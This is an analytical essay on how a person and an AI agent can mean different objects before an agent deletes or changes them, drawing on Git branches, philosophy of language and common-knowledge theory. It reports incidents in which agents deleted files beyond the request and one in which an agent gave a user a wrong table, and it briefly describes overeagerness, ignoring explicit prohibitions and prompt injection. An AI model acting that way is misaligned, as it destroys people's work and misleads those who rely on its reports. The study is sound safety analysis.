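# Checking that a person and an AI agent mean the same objects before the agent acts

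## The problem and the terms it needs

When a person asks an AI agent to delete, move or change a group of objects, the agent has to work out which objects the person means, and it can get this wrong. It may then run every command correctly and still destroy work that somebody wanted, and the person often finds out only afterwards. People run the same risk when they give each other instructions, and psychologists have studied for decades how speakers check that they mean the same thing. Their findings bear on what an agent should ask or show before it acts.

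Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* includes an example adapted from the company's internal incident log. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on a remote server, wrote a pattern that matched some of them, and issued a command to delete the matches. The user may have meant only the branches on their own computer. Anthropic doesn't give the number of branches or the user's account of what they wanted, so outsiders cannot tell how much the agent's selection differed from what the user meant.

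Programmers keep a project's files and their change history in a repository. *Branches*, from the documentation of the repository hosting service GitHub, describes a branch as a contained area of a repository where a developer can build a feature or fix a bug apart from everyone else's changes. When the work is ready, the developer merges it into the main branch and has little further use for the old one. Nobody has to delete old branches, so they accumulate and people ask for a cleanup.

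The same branch name can exist in more than one place. According to *Remote Branches*, a chapter in the manual for Git, the program that manages such repositories, branches on a developer's machine do not synchronise automatically with those on the server. The developer's machine can also hold a remote-tracking branch, which records where the server's branch stood at the last contact. Deleting a local branch removes it from one person's computer, but deleting the branch on the server affects everyone who works from it.

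Anthropic calls the deletion in its example irreversible, which is a little strong. Deleting a branch on a server removes only a pointer to the work, and the server generally keeps the work itself until it next clears out unused data. An accidental deletion is therefore, in the manual's words, "often easy to recover". But someone has to notice the deletion before then, and that person may be a colleague who never saw the request.

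### Agents, harnesses and permission prompts

An agent is a language model that uses tools to act on files, accounts or services. Its defining feature, according to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*, is that the model decides for itself how to reach the user's goal, in a loop of planning, acting, observing the result and adjusting. The model cannot act on files, accounts or services directly. It produces a tool call, which is structured text that names an operation and its details, such as a Git command to run. The harness, a program around the model, carries out the call and returns the result. The harness also controls when to stop and ask the user.

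The word "harness" is fairly new in this sense, and writers define it differently. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) includes all the software and configuration through which a model receives context, uses tools and produces effects outside itself. Bonamy and Choi (2026) introduce the harness of OpenAI's coding agent in *Codex as a platform* and list enforcing approval policies as one of its functions. Anthropic's account of trustworthy agents uses the word more narrowly, for the instructions and guardrails under which the model operates. The ability to hold back a tool call matters most here.

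In the old-branches case, the agent first listed the branches, which changed nothing, and then issued the deletion. Between those two steps, it had already chosen which branches to delete, and every branch still existed. Any check that the user and agent meant the same branches had to happen then.

The usual way to check is a permission prompt, in which the harness has the user allow or refuse one action. If that action is a command containing a pattern, such as "delete everything that matches", the user may approve it without seeing any branch names. Prompts have also become rarer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from August, new sessions of that coding agent on the Pro, Max and Team plans would send tool calls to an automated classifier, partly because users were approving nearly every prompt. When Anthropic introduced the feature, it said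 the classifier's instructions treat "clean up my branches" as insufficient authority for a batch delete. That would prevent the damage in the incident, but it would not establish which branches the user wanted to delete.

### Two sets and the gap between them

An action's target set is the set of objects it will change, such as files, branches, database records or the recipients of an email. The intended set is the target set that the person has in mind, or would endorse on seeing it. The agent's set is the target set that the agent will act on. Overreach refers to objects in the agent's set but not in the intended set, and omission refers to objects in the intended set but not in the agent's set.

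The words "or would endorse on seeing it" are there because people seldom have a list in mind. Someone who wants the old branches deleted may have a rule in mind without knowing which branches satisfy it. They may even decide the rule is wrong once they see that it includes a branch they had forgotten. The harness can often compute the agent's set exactly before the agent acts. The intended set is harder to determine because it exists only in the person's mind, and part of it doesn't exist until something prompts them to think about it.

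Suppose a team's repository has 60 branches on the server. A developer asks an agent to delete the old branches, and by "old" she means the 14 that her colleagues have already merged. The agent instead selects every branch without a commit (a saved change) in the past three months, the same cut-off that GitHub's *Viewing branches in your repository* gives for "stale" branches. It selects 20 branches, of which 12 are among the developer's 14 and eight hold unmerged work. It misses the other two merged branches because somebody committed to them recently.

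| | Agent would delete | Agent would leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| Developer wants it deleted | 12 | 2 (omissions) |
| Developer wants it kept | 8 (overreach) | 38 |

Two standard measures from information retrieval summarise the mismatch. Write *I* for the intended set and *A* for the agent's set. Precision is the share of the agent's set that the person intended, and recall is the share of the intended set that the agent found:

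- precision = |*A* ∩ *I*| / |*A*| = 12/20 = 0.60
- recall = |*A* ∩ *I*| / |*I*| = 12/14 ≈ 0.86

A cruder measure is the number of branches that the agent treats as the developer would wish, which is 50 out of 60. This number is high mainly because it includes 38 branches that neither party wanted to delete. In a repository with 600 branches and the same mistakes, it would be 590 out of 600, and the developer would still lose eight branches she wanted to keep.

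Overreach and omission rarely do equal harm. The developer can delete two leftover branches tomorrow, but the eight unmerged ones may contain weeks of someone's work. In other tasks, omission does more harm. If an administrator asks an agent to close the accounts of everyone who has left a company, an omission leaves a former employee with access, while overreach locks a current employee out until somebody restores the account.

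### Objects, operation and side effects

An agent that identifies the right objects can still misjudge the scope of the action and perform the wrong operation on them. Even if the agent had found exactly the 14 merged branches, it might have deleted them on the server when the developer wanted them deleted only from her laptop, or deleted them when she wanted them renamed and archived.

The action may also affect things outside the target set. Developers propose a merge by opening a pull request, which collects the discussion and review of a branch. GitHub's *Delete a branch with an open pull request* (2022) announced that users could now delete such a branch on the website, and that doing so would close every open pull request associated with it. The website asks the user to confirm first, but an agent that deletes the branch with a Git command skips that confirmation. If any of the eight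 unwanted deletions in the example involved an open pull request, a colleague's review would close along with it, and a bare list of branch names would not show this.

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes a comparable division in a benchmark of maintenance tasks for coding agents, such as deleting stale branches. The division comes from an access control model published by NIST, the US standards agency, in which a request has an action, an object and an environment. In the benchmark, the environment is either a contained development system or a shared one where a mistake affects other people. An instruction can leave any of these unclear while making the others clear. An instruction is underspecified if it fits more than one target set or more than one operation.

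Ji and colleagues score each task using two sets, the objects the agent should change and everything it must leave untouched. Their categories do not exactly match the terms above. They record a "wrong target" when the agent acts on an object other than the intended one, which is overreach. Their "overscope" also covers a needlessly destructive command on the right object, which is an error in the operation rather than in the target set. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) uses "overreach" more broadly still, to include an agent that telephones an airport unasked or reads someone's bank activity to help with a travel budget.

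### Misunderstanding and other causes

The eight branches could disappear for reasons that have little to do with misunderstanding. One is lack of skill, which research on agents that exceed their brief usually sets aside. When Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) built a taxonomy of failures from users' Reddit posts in *Babysitting AI Agents*, they excluded cases where an agent simply could not solve the problem. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) likewise treats the risk as one of authorization, and gives the example of a request to tidy a directory of five files. A cautious agent removes the obvious rubbish and asks about the rest. An overeager agent also tidies competently, but it deletes an old settings file that holds the only copy of the production credentials. Ji and colleagues found much the same in their logs. Where the instruction left the target unclear, agents picked a plausible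 object from the surroundings and acted on it, with no sign of trouble using the tools.

The distinction between skill and understanding blurs in one case that matters for checking. An agent may understand that "old" means merged but write a faulty filter that also selects unmerged branches. If it tells the developer "I will delete the merged branches", she will agree because that is what she wants, even though the agent would delete unmerged branches too.

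Disobedience is different from misunderstanding. If the developer had written "only merged branches, leave everything else alone", an agent that deleted the other eight would have disobeyed a clear instruction. Mittal and colleagues use one category for ignoring an explicit instruction and another for acting outside the intended scope of the task. An explicit prohibition can help to distinguish the two in practice. When Lim and Neo (2026) added one against bypassing file protections in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, two of three models stopped entirely and one continued.

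A third party can also be the cause. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as an email that tells it to forward the user's last ten messages. Clearer wording from the user does not remove this danger, because the agent is then following someone else's instructions.

Misunderstanding is hardest to distinguish from overeagerness. In its post on auto mode, Anthropic separates overeager agents, which understand the goal but take more initiative than the user would approve, from agents that make honest mistakes, such as assuming that someone else's branch is their own. Yet the post attributes the deletion of remote branches to a "misinterpreted instruction" and, a sentence later, to overeagerness, and perhaps it was both. A user who saw the branch names beforehand could have stopped the deletion either way, so checking the target set can help even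 when the cause is unclear.

### From conversation to agents

The idea of treating such failures as a problem of conversation predates current agents. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) traces it to the psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan, who in 1991 described how people in conversation build common ground, meaning what both take to be known and accepted by both. Grounding is the joint work of establishing that a listener has understood what a speaker said. Brennan applied the theory to computers, arguing that users need evidence that the machine has understood them and resort to laborious checks when a system gives poor feedback. Later researchers built dialogue systems that weighed uncertainty about a user's goal against the benefits and drawbacks of acting. One of these systems used a smoothly changing colour to show users its estimate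 of how well grounded it was.

In November 2024, Bansal and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, extended this line of work to language-model agents by listing twelve communication problems. Several concern the target set directly, including what the user wants the agent to achieve, what the agent is about to do, and what side effects it has caused. In one hypothetical example, an agent managing server storage deletes files that nobody has opened for some time, including project documents the user had meant to review first. They recommend that agents get permission before expensive or irreversible steps. In another example, a user receives so many notices from an agent about scheduled posts that he overlooks the one that matters. They do not measure how often either problem occurs. They use "common ground" to mean working agreement on the task, without suggesting that agents understand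 as people do. How much checking this agreement requires depends on what is at stake. Researchers who study conversation call the standard the grounding criterion, which is met when both parties believe they understand each other well enough for current purposes.

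## How the same words can pick out different objects

Philosophers of language distinguish a description's extension, the set of objects it fits, from its intension, the condition an object must meet to belong to that set. Rudolf Carnap gave the distinction its modern form in *Meaning and Necessity* (1947). Logicians now usually treat an intension as a function that takes a complete state of affairs and returns the set of objects that meet the condition in that state. In W. V. Quine's well-known example, "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" fit the same animals but differ in meaning.

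Requests to agents raise the opposite problem, where one condition picks out two different sets of objects. Suppose the developer had said "merged" instead of "old", and she and the agent defined "merged" the same way. If the agent checked the remote-tracking branches on her laptop, which she last updated on Tuesday, when her colleagues had merged only 11 of the 14, it would miss three branches. A condition picks out only one set of objects for any given facts, so a person and an agent who share a condition can differ over the objects only if they apply it to different facts.

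Most requests don't fix the condition that completely. "Old branches" picks out a set only once somebody settles where to look and how old is old. A rough formula keeps these apart:

agent's set = *f*(*d*, *s*, *w*)

Here *f* is the ordinary meaning of the words, *d* is the domain (the objects under consideration), *s* is the standard for any vague word, and *w* is the state of the files and accounts when the agent acts. The person arrives at a set in the same way, but uses their own *d* and *s* and their beliefs about *w*.

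### Unspoken limits on "all" and "every"

A teacher who announces that everyone passed means everyone in the class. Kai von Fintel, in his dissertation *Restrictions on Quantifier Domains* (1994), analyses such limits with a hidden variable attached to the word "every", whose value comes from the context. Jason Stanley and Zoltán Gendler Szabó, in *On Quantifier Domain Restriction* (2000), attach the variable to the noun instead. On their account, simplified a little, "every branch" ranges over

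{*x* : *x* is a branch} ∩ *D*

where *D* is a set that the context supplies. One argument for a variable is that the limit can shift within a single sentence. In Stanley and Szabó's example, "In most of John's classes, he fails exactly three Frenchmen", the speaker means three Frenchmen in each class, so *D* changes from class to class. "In each repository, delete every old branch" works the same way.

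Kent Bach and others deny that the sentence contains any such variable. They hold that "everyone passed" literally covers everyone there is, and that listeners infer the narrower claim the speaker means. On either theory, an agent has to get *D* from somewhere other than the words.

In practice, the speaker may also have no definite *D* for the agent to recover. Howard Wettstein pointed out in 1981 that a phrase such as "the table" usually has many acceptable completions. Similarly, the developer might accept "on my laptop", "that I created" or "in this project" without having chosen between them. She has no reason to choose while they all cover the same branches. But once she downloads a colleague's branch to review it, the first two cover different branches, because that branch is on her laptop but she did not create it.

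The deletion in Anthropic's incident log may be a case of this kind, since "clean up old branches" contains no mention of a place.

### Vague words

A word is vague if it has borderline cases that no further fact would settle. "Old" is vague because nobody can name the day on which a branch becomes old. The philosopher Kit Fine proposed in 1975 considering every acceptable way of making a vague word precise. Suppose that in the developer's repository of 60 branches, 27 have had no commit for at least two months, 20 for at least three months and 11 for at least six months. If any cut-off between two and six months is acceptable, 11 branches are definitely old, because they count as old on every cut-off, and 16 are borderline. An agent that chooses three months treats nine of the borderline branches as old and the other seven as not old, though the meaning of "old" doesn't justify that choice.

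But no cut-off would produce the developer's 14 branches, because she chooses branches by whether they have been merged, not by date. A shorter cut-off might include the two that the agent missed, but it would still include the eight with unmerged work. "Unused" has the same weakness, since an automated build may read a branch every night even if nobody has edited it for a year.

Replacing a vague word with a technical one doesn't always remove the ambiguity. Git counts a branch as merged if its latest commit is in the main branch's history. GitHub also offers a "squash" merge, which combines a branch's changes into one new commit on the main branch. The original commits never enter the main branch's history, so Git's test counts the branch as unmerged even though the main branch contains all of its changes. A developer who merges this way and an agent that runs Git's test will therefore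 count different branches as merged.

Sometimes the person has already written down a standard somewhere else. The newsletter Explained Without Fluff describes an agent assigned to clean up 38 files, some stale and some the only record of past decisions. The agent first read the writer's file of conventions, which required preserving rules and historical data during any cleanup. It then found that the folder was explicitly labeled as authoritative, and it changed its plan. If it had selected files for cleanup by age alone, it would have included some that the writer's rules protected. This is one person's account of their own setup, but the mechanism is plausible.

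### Particular things already in mind

Even a precise description can leave open what the person wants. *Reference and Definite Descriptions* (Keith Donnellan, 1966) distinguishes two uses of phrases such as "Smith's murderer". In the attributive use, a detective who finds the body and says that Smith's murderer must be insane means whoever killed Smith. In the referential use, a spectator at the trial who says the same about the man in the dock means that man, even if he is innocent.

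He applied the distinction to orders as well. Suppose someone says "Bring me the book on the table", with a particular book in mind, and the book is lying beside the table. A helper can bring it and ask whether this is the one. Suppose instead that the speaker has heard that somebody put a book on a valuable antique table, and gives the same order to have it removed. If there is no book on the table, the helper cannot carry out the order, because no other book could be the one the speaker meant.

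Suppose the developer asks the agent to delete "the contractor's branches". The contractor created six branches, but the developer is thinking of three she saw that morning, one of which a colleague created. The agent should delete all six on the attributive reading and those three on the referential reading, and only two branches are in both sets. Saul Kripke argued in 1977 that the phrase means the same in both uses, and that the difference is between what the words refer to and what the speaker is trying to talk about. Whether or not he is right, the agent has only the words. To tell which use this is, it would have to learn whether she would want to delete a branch that fits the description but that she had not thought of, or one she had thought of that does not fit.

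### One name with two bearers

Even a name can mean different objects to different people, as in the English case of *Raffles v Wichelhaus* (1864). The parties agreed on the sale of 125 bales of Surat cotton, to arrive "ex Peerless from Bombay". Two ships called Peerless sailed from Bombay that season, one in October and the other in December. The buyers said they had meant the October ship and refused the cotton the seller offered from the December one. Their lawyer argued that the parties had never agreed on the same thing, so no contract bound them. The court found for the buyers without giving reasons.

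Lawyers have argued over the reasons ever since. Oliver Wendell Holmes held in *The Common Law* (1881) that private intentions did not matter, and that the contract failed because each party had used the name of a different ship and so had, in effect, said a different thing. On either view, the two sides could have read the contract back to each other word for word and found nothing wrong. One of them had to mention something that differed between the ships, such as the month of sailing, to expose the problem.

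Different things on a computer often share a name. A branch on a laptop can have the same name as one on the server, and most projects contain several files called "readme" or "config". The agent's own scripts can also reuse a name. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* attributes that loss to a "variable collision", a term programmers generally use when two parts of a program give one name to different things.

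### Names that lead somewhere else

In September 2026 a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The post has since disappeared. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* described the deletion as alleged, and Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, found no independent confirmation of its scale. The details below are therefore based on the developer's own analysis.

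According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the developer was working on a project that analysed historical data on stock options, and had told the agent to copy the files it needed, fix and test the copies, and leave the original working environment unchanged. Ten of eleven repair jobs went smoothly. The last was to rebuild the test copy, which the developer called a mirror. The agent found that the existing script could not update the mirror in place, so it wrote its own script to remove the old mirror.

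The mirror contained 614 directory junctions. A junction is a Windows feature that looks like an ordinary folder but leads to a folder elsewhere on the disk, in this case to the live project. The agent's script followed the junctions and deleted the files they led to, but left the junctions in place. It logged 55,550 deleted files, of which 7,332 belonged to the old mirror, so the precision, as defined earlier, was 7,332/55,550, or about 0.13. The script also deleted most of the project's local Git history. Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had the files' contents, and the developer had no up-to-date copy on a server.

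On this account, the developer and the agent both took the job to be clearing out the old mirror, and the developer had explicitly put the originals off limits. But a file reached through a junction has a path that begins with the mirror's name, so it appears to be inside the mirror. If the agent had shown the developer a plain list of paths, every line could have looked right, although a total of 55,550 might have seemed high. To show that some files were outside the mirror, the list would have had to include each file's actual location.

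Shorthand can cause the same problem even in a single command. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes Claude's diagnosis of a command that had wiped most of a user's Mac. The command, as quoted, listed three project folders for deletion and then "~/", which stands for the user's entire home directory. Someone skimming the command could easily have missed what those last two characters meant.

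### Wrong beliefs about what an object is

An agent can also target the folder it intends to and be wrong about what that folder contains. In August 2026 a Reddit user said they had asked Claude Opus 5 to back up their system. According to the user's account in Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*, the agent concluded that it had put the backup in the wrong place and issued a command to delete the misplaced copy, but the folder it deleted was the user's own profile folder. The user wrote of losing an "entire drive", but the command covered only the profile.

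Tom's Hardware offers a likely explanation. Windows keeps user profiles under C:\Users\, but the agent was working in a Unix-style shell (a program for typing commands), where the same location appears as /c/Users/. The agent apparently mistook the unfamiliar path for a stray folder it had created. That would be the reverse of the Peerless case, with two names for one thing. The user could hardly have prevented this by describing the target better, because they had asked for a backup, not a deletion.

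The developer Nick Davidov says a similar mistake destroyed his family's photographs after he asked Anthropic's Claude Cowork to "organize" his wife's desktop. In a screenshot that Futurism quotes, the agent wrote that its script had deleted the existing photo collection, which it had mistaken for a separate empty folder.

Sometimes the agent passes its mistaken belief on to the person. *I let Claude delete my local OneDrive*, by cmdaltr, describes two storage folders left by a double installation of Microsoft's file-syncing program, one of 52 GB and one of 93 GB, with long and nearly identical names. The writer asked Claude to investigate, received a table, and relied on it to delete the 93 GB folder. The table was wrong, and the data survived only because the cloud already held a full copy. The writer knew the name and size of the folder being deleted, but had learned the wrong role for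 it from the agent.

### The right objects and the wrong operation

Words for operations, such as "update", "clean up" and "export", also cover a range of possible actions. A person and an agent can agree on which file they mean and still expect different things to happen to it.

A mishap in November 2026 may be an example of the same words picking out different objects. William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes and went to lunch. Al Watan's *Claude يحذف منهج أستاذ جامعي* (2026) reports that when he came back, the agent had deleted his 2023 constitutional law notes and his final syllabus for autumn 2026. He later recovered everything through Dropbox.

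The example does not clearly show the same words picking out different files. If the 2023 notes were the ones he wanted renumbered, the agent acted on the right file but did the wrong thing to it. But no report suggests that the syllabus was part of the request, so deleting it was overreach. There is also no sign that the agent took "update" to mean "delete". PC Format's *„Masz prawo być zły”* (2026) prints a Polish translation of a message in which the agent called the deletion an accident and said it had found one wrong citation and had not edited the notes. The published accounts rest on Baude's post and that message, and they do not explain how the request led to the deletion.

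Rowe (2026) asked Claude to export a set of slides as a PDF and put it in the same folder as the source file. That folder already held a PDF with the same name, which the conversion overwrote, and Rowe had no backup. "My prompt was clear", he writes, and he blames himself for not thinking it through. He and the agent agreed on the source, the format and the folder, but he had not considered that exporting a file means saving it under a name, and that a folder can hold only one file under each name.

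### A set that changes after the agreement

All of these differences can exist when the person speaks, but others arise later. An intension takes the state of the world as its input, so the same condition can pick out different objects on Friday and on Monday.

Suppose the developer and her agent agree on Friday to delete the merged branches, and she sees a correct list of 14. Over the weekend, a colleague merges two more branches, and another adds new work to one of the 14. If the agent applies the rule again on Monday, it will find 15 branches, including two she has never seen listed. If it works from Friday's list, it will delete 14, including the one that now holds unmerged work. Donnellan's distinction applies here too, since the rule suits someone who meant whatever is merged and the list suits someone who meant those particular branches. Neither protects her fully, because a branch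 can keep its name while its contents change. In computer security, this general weakness is called "time of check to time of use", and some tools tie an approved list to the action that follows it.

The gap can be shorter than a weekend. The newsletter spikelab describes a repository with two automatic scripts. One added each file that Claude edited to Git's index, the list of what the next commit will contain, and the other committed any changes it found there when Claude stopped. When the index went missing, the first script created a new one containing a single file. The second script then made a commit, and Git recorded 875 deletions because the previous commit had contained 876 files. An AI-generated note described the commit as the removal of archived logs and obsolete project files. The owner's rule, "commit whatever has changed", was sensible and its wording stayed the same, but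 losing the index changed which files it covered.

### What better wording can remove

A person can fix *d* and *s* by saying more. "On the server, delete every branch whose pull request somebody has merged, including squash merges, whether or not I have seen it" settles the place, the standard, the operation and Donnellan's question. But the developer has to know that each of those points is ambiguous to write that sentence, and a cotton merchant who has heard of only one Peerless has no reason to add the sailing month.

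No instruction can determine *w*, because *w* depends on facts about the computer that the person may not know and that may change. The developer in the September case had already said to leave the originals alone, which is the instruction one would recommend in hindsight.

| Source of the difference | Can better wording remove it? | What a look-up would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Unspoken limit | Yes, if the person states it | Where each object is |
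| Vague word | Mostly | The borderline cases |
| Rule or particular things in mind | Yes | Objects that fit but were not in mind, and the reverse |
| Two bearers of one name | Only if the person knows of both | A detail that differs between them |
| Name that leads elsewhere | Rarely | Where the name finally leads |
| Wrong belief about an object | Rarely | What the object contains and what uses it |
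| Operation | Mostly | The state of things afterwards, including overwritten files |
| Change over time | No, although a person can say whether the rule or the list governs | The set at the moment of action |

These incidents became public because they did damage or nearly did, so they don't show how often agents act on the wrong target. Controlled tests measure that better. The incidents do suggest that precise language can't always prevent this mistake, even when both sides are careful.

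Wording that restricts the operation instead of the objects can help even when the facts are hidden. "Make a backup and delete nothing" does not depend on what the agent believes about any folder, so an agent that obeyed it would have left the August user's profile alone. The same instruction would have been useless in September, when the job required a deletion. An agent could also have obeyed it fully and still overwritten Rowe's PDF.

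## What makes an understanding shared

Even when an instruction allows two readings, a person and an agent sometimes pick out the same objects by luck. Suppose that none of the 14 merged branches has had a commit in over three months, and every other branch has had one in the last three months. The agent's three-month rule still isn't what the developer meant by "old", but this time it selects exactly her 14 branches. The agent deletes them, and its precision and recall are both 1.

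Nothing went wrong, yet it would be odd to say that the two had understood each other. It helps to separate four conditions:

1. The intended set and the agent's set coincide.
2. The developer and the agent each believe that the sets coincide.
3. Each also believes that the other believes it.
4. The developer has accepted the set as what the agent may act on.

The lucky deletion meets more of these conditions than one might expect. The agent deleted exactly the branches the developer meant. She assumes that it understood her, it proceeds as though it had, and neither has any reason to think the other doubts it. They are right only because of how the commit dates happened to fall. If she makes the same request next month, when a colleague's unfinished branch has been idle for long enough, the agent will delete that branch too.

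Only acceptance is clearly missing, because she never saw which branches the agent had chosen. If she had read the 14 names and agreed, she would have authorised the deletion, whatever the agent's reason for choosing them. But she would have agreed only to those 14 deletions, not to a three-month rule, so the agent could not rely on her answer next month. She can also accept a set that isn't what she wants, for example by approving a list of 20 branches without noticing that it includes eight she needs.

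### From separate beliefs to common ground

Two people can know the same thing without it being common ground between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) gives an example in which Betty emails Fred to say she will be in town tomorrow, then separately sends Barney the same message. Both men know her plans, but neither knows that the other does. If she instead writes to both in a single email, her visit becomes common ground between them.

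Stephen Schiffer, in *Meaning* (1972), gave a demanding account of the difference. Two people mutually know a proposition *p* if each knows *p*, each knows that the other knows *p*, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end. Computer scientists write E*p* for "everyone in the group knows *p*" and define common knowledge, C*p*, in the same way:

C*p* = E*p* ∧ EE*p* ∧ EEE*p* ∧ …

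Clark and Marshall (1981) show in *Definite reference and mutual knowledge* why one might want so many layers. Ann and Bob read in the early newspaper that the Roxy cinema is showing *A Day at the Races*. The late edition corrects this to *Monkey Business*. Bob sees the correction and circles it in red. Ann later sees the correction and his circle, but Bob doesn't know this. Both now know which film is showing, and Ann knows that Bob knows. But if she asks him whether he has ever seen the movie showing at the Roxy tonight, he will probably think she means *A Day at the Races*, because he believes she has read only the early edition. Clark and Marshall add a layer to fix this, then give a more complicated story in which the extra layer isn't enough, and show that this could go on forever.

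Nobody can check an endless list, and people refer to films in seconds. Clark and Marshall's way out comes from David Lewis, who argued in *Convention* (1969) that a single situation can supply all the layers at once. In an example they adapt from Schiffer, Ann and Bob sit at a table with a candle between them, and each sees the other looking at it. On Lewis's account, a situation makes *p* common knowledge if:

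- everyone has reason to believe that they are in the situation;
- the situation gives everyone reason to believe that everyone has reason to believe this;
- the situation gives everyone reason to believe *p*.

Ann doesn't have to work through the layers, because she could derive any of them if needed. But she must assume that Bob is paying attention, is looking when she is, and reasons roughly as she does. She has to assume more when the evidence is weaker. For example, if someone has since removed the candle, she must assume that Bob remembers it, and if she only told him about it, she must assume that he understood her.

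Lewis defined "common knowledge" in terms of reasons to believe rather than actual beliefs, and later recognised that the name was misleading. His definition is easier to satisfy than one that requires actual beliefs. Nobody holds infinitely many beliefs about a candle, but a person can have good reason for each of them and form only the first few.

Stalnaker's *Common Ground* (2002) loosens the idea in another way. He defines something as common ground if everyone accepts it, meaning they treat it as true, for the purpose of the conversation, everyone believes that everyone accepts it, and so on. Suppose Alice says that the man drinking a martini is a philosopher, and Bob knows that the glass contains Perrier. Bob may accept the description anyway, since he can tell which man she means.

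Stalnaker calls a conversation's context defective when the parties take different things for granted, and points out that they may all fail to notice. This happened in the original case, when the agent selected 20 branches. Neither the developer nor the agent asked what the other meant, because each had good reason to think they agreed.

### The argument that no exchange of messages is enough

If a shared understanding requires every layer of knowledge, there is an argument that a person and an agent can never establish one. It starts from a puzzle the computer scientist Jim Gray formulated in 1978. Two generals are camped on separate hills above an enemy. They will win if they attack together, but either will lose if he attacks alone. They can communicate only through a messenger, who may get lost or be captured. General A sends word to attack at dawn, and the messenger gets through. A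 doesn't know this, so General B sends the messenger back with an acknowledgement. B then doesn't know whether the acknowledgement arrived, and A won't attack without it, so A has to acknowledge it in turn. Each successful trip adds one more layer.

Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, give a proof that no number of trips is enough. Suppose a plan guaranteed a joint attack after some number of delivered messages. The general who sent the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Because neither general ever attacks alone, the other must attack even if that message did not arrive, so the plan would have worked without it. The same reasoning applies to each earlier message, so the plan would have to work with no messages delivered, which is impossible because B would never have heard of it.

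They also prove two more general results. Under any plan that works, generals who attack have common knowledge that they are attacking. And where messages may fail, nothing can become common knowledge unless it would have been common knowledge with no messages at all. A sceptic can apply this to the branches:

1. To share an understanding of which branches to delete, the developer and the agent need common knowledge of it.
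2. Messages that may fail never produce common knowledge.
3. The developer and the agent have only such messages.
4. So they can never verify that they share an understanding.

The mathematics behind premise 2 is sound, but premise 1 is too strong. The generals need common knowledge because each of them is ruined if he acts alone. When the agent deletes branches, nobody else has to act, and it is safe to wait. If the developer's approval never arrives, the agent deletes nothing. The agent needs to know that the developer accepted the list, but she does not need to know that it knows this. Halpern and Moses themselves describe tasks for which a limited number of layers of knowledge is enough. People in ordinary conversation also settle for less than certainty, as the grounding criterion allows.

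The argument regains some force when both sides have to act together. For example, the developer might have to lift the server's protection at the moment the agent starts deleting. The argument also matters if she changes her mind, because she can't be sure her "stop" will arrive in time.

Even the generals can coordinate well if they accept a small risk of acting differently. George Varghese and Nancy Lynch devised a method in which one general draws a secret random number between 1 and *R*, the number of rounds of messages, and includes it in his messages. Each general counts the layers of knowledge he has reached, and attacks only if his count is at least as high as the secret number. The two counts never differ by more than one, so the generals act differently only if their counts differ and the secret number equals the higher one. The probability of this is at most 1/*R*, or one in a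 hundred with a hundred rounds. *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (Lehnherr and Rajsbaum, 2026) tightened the proof that no method can do better against the worst pattern of lost messages.

Modern networks lose few messages, so this worst case hardly matters to an agent. A reader is more likely to misunderstand a message, or not read it, than to never receive it. Halpern warns in *A computer scientist looks at game theory* that the chance of a communication failure is often hard to characterise in practice, and the chance of a misreading must be harder still. Misreadings also tend to repeat. If the developer and the agent understand "old" differently, asking "Delete the old branches?" and getting a "Yes" ten times is no safer than doing so once.

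Showing the branches to both parties works better. If the harness prints the 14 names in the session, they appear on the developer's screen and in the text the model receives, like the candle on the table. Halpern and Moses note that when processors base all their knowledge on a common memory, the layers of knowledge become equivalent, so whatever one processor knows is common knowledge.

A visible list can provide what Lewis asked for, good reason to believe each layer, even though the sceptic can reply that the list also reaches her screen as a message, which she may not be there to see. She has to be paying attention, and the list on the screen has to be the one the agent will act on. If the interface shows ten names and "4 more", she and the agent are not looking at the same list.

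### Whether an agent can share anything

All of these accounts rely on knowledge, belief or something close to belief, and one might object that a language model has none of these. If so, asking whether the agent believes that the sets coincide makes no sense, and only the developer has the understanding that is supposed to be shared.

Halpern and Moses attribute knowledge to processors without assuming that processors are aware of anything. On their main definition, a processor knows a fact if the fact holds in every situation that would look the same to it. By this definition, an agent knows that the developer approved the 14 branches if she approved them in every situation where its session would look the same. Someone with the logs could check this without answering any questions about minds.

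One can likewise restate the conditions without referring to the agent's beliefs. To replace the condition that the agent believes the sets coincide, one can check which branches its command will delete. To replace the condition that it believes the developer agrees, one can check what it has recorded about her answer and whether it would have acted differently if she had given another. These checks wouldn't show that the agent understands anything, but they could still stop it from deleting the eight branches.

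Some philosophers treat common ground, even between people, mainly as a set of commitments rather than beliefs. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fred tells Wilma that he will mow the lawn. If she laughs it off as a joke, she can't hold him to it later, because a commitment to another person requires that person to accept it. It is doubtful whether a program can owe anyone anything, but a harness can record who proposed what and whether the other party agreed.

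Halpern and Moses acknowledge a weakness in their definition. It counts a processor as knowing everything that follows from its information, even if the processor never draws the conclusion. An agent could therefore "know" that the developer never approved a deletion and still carry it out.

### Proposals that the user never accepted

Understanding a proposal is different from agreeing to it. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) describe how an understanding becomes part of two people's shared knowledge once they accept that the listener has understood. Suppose the agent finishes a cleanup and adds, "From now on I'll delete any branch that has been idle for three months." The developer may understand this and reply by asking why a test is failing, without having agreed to the deletions.

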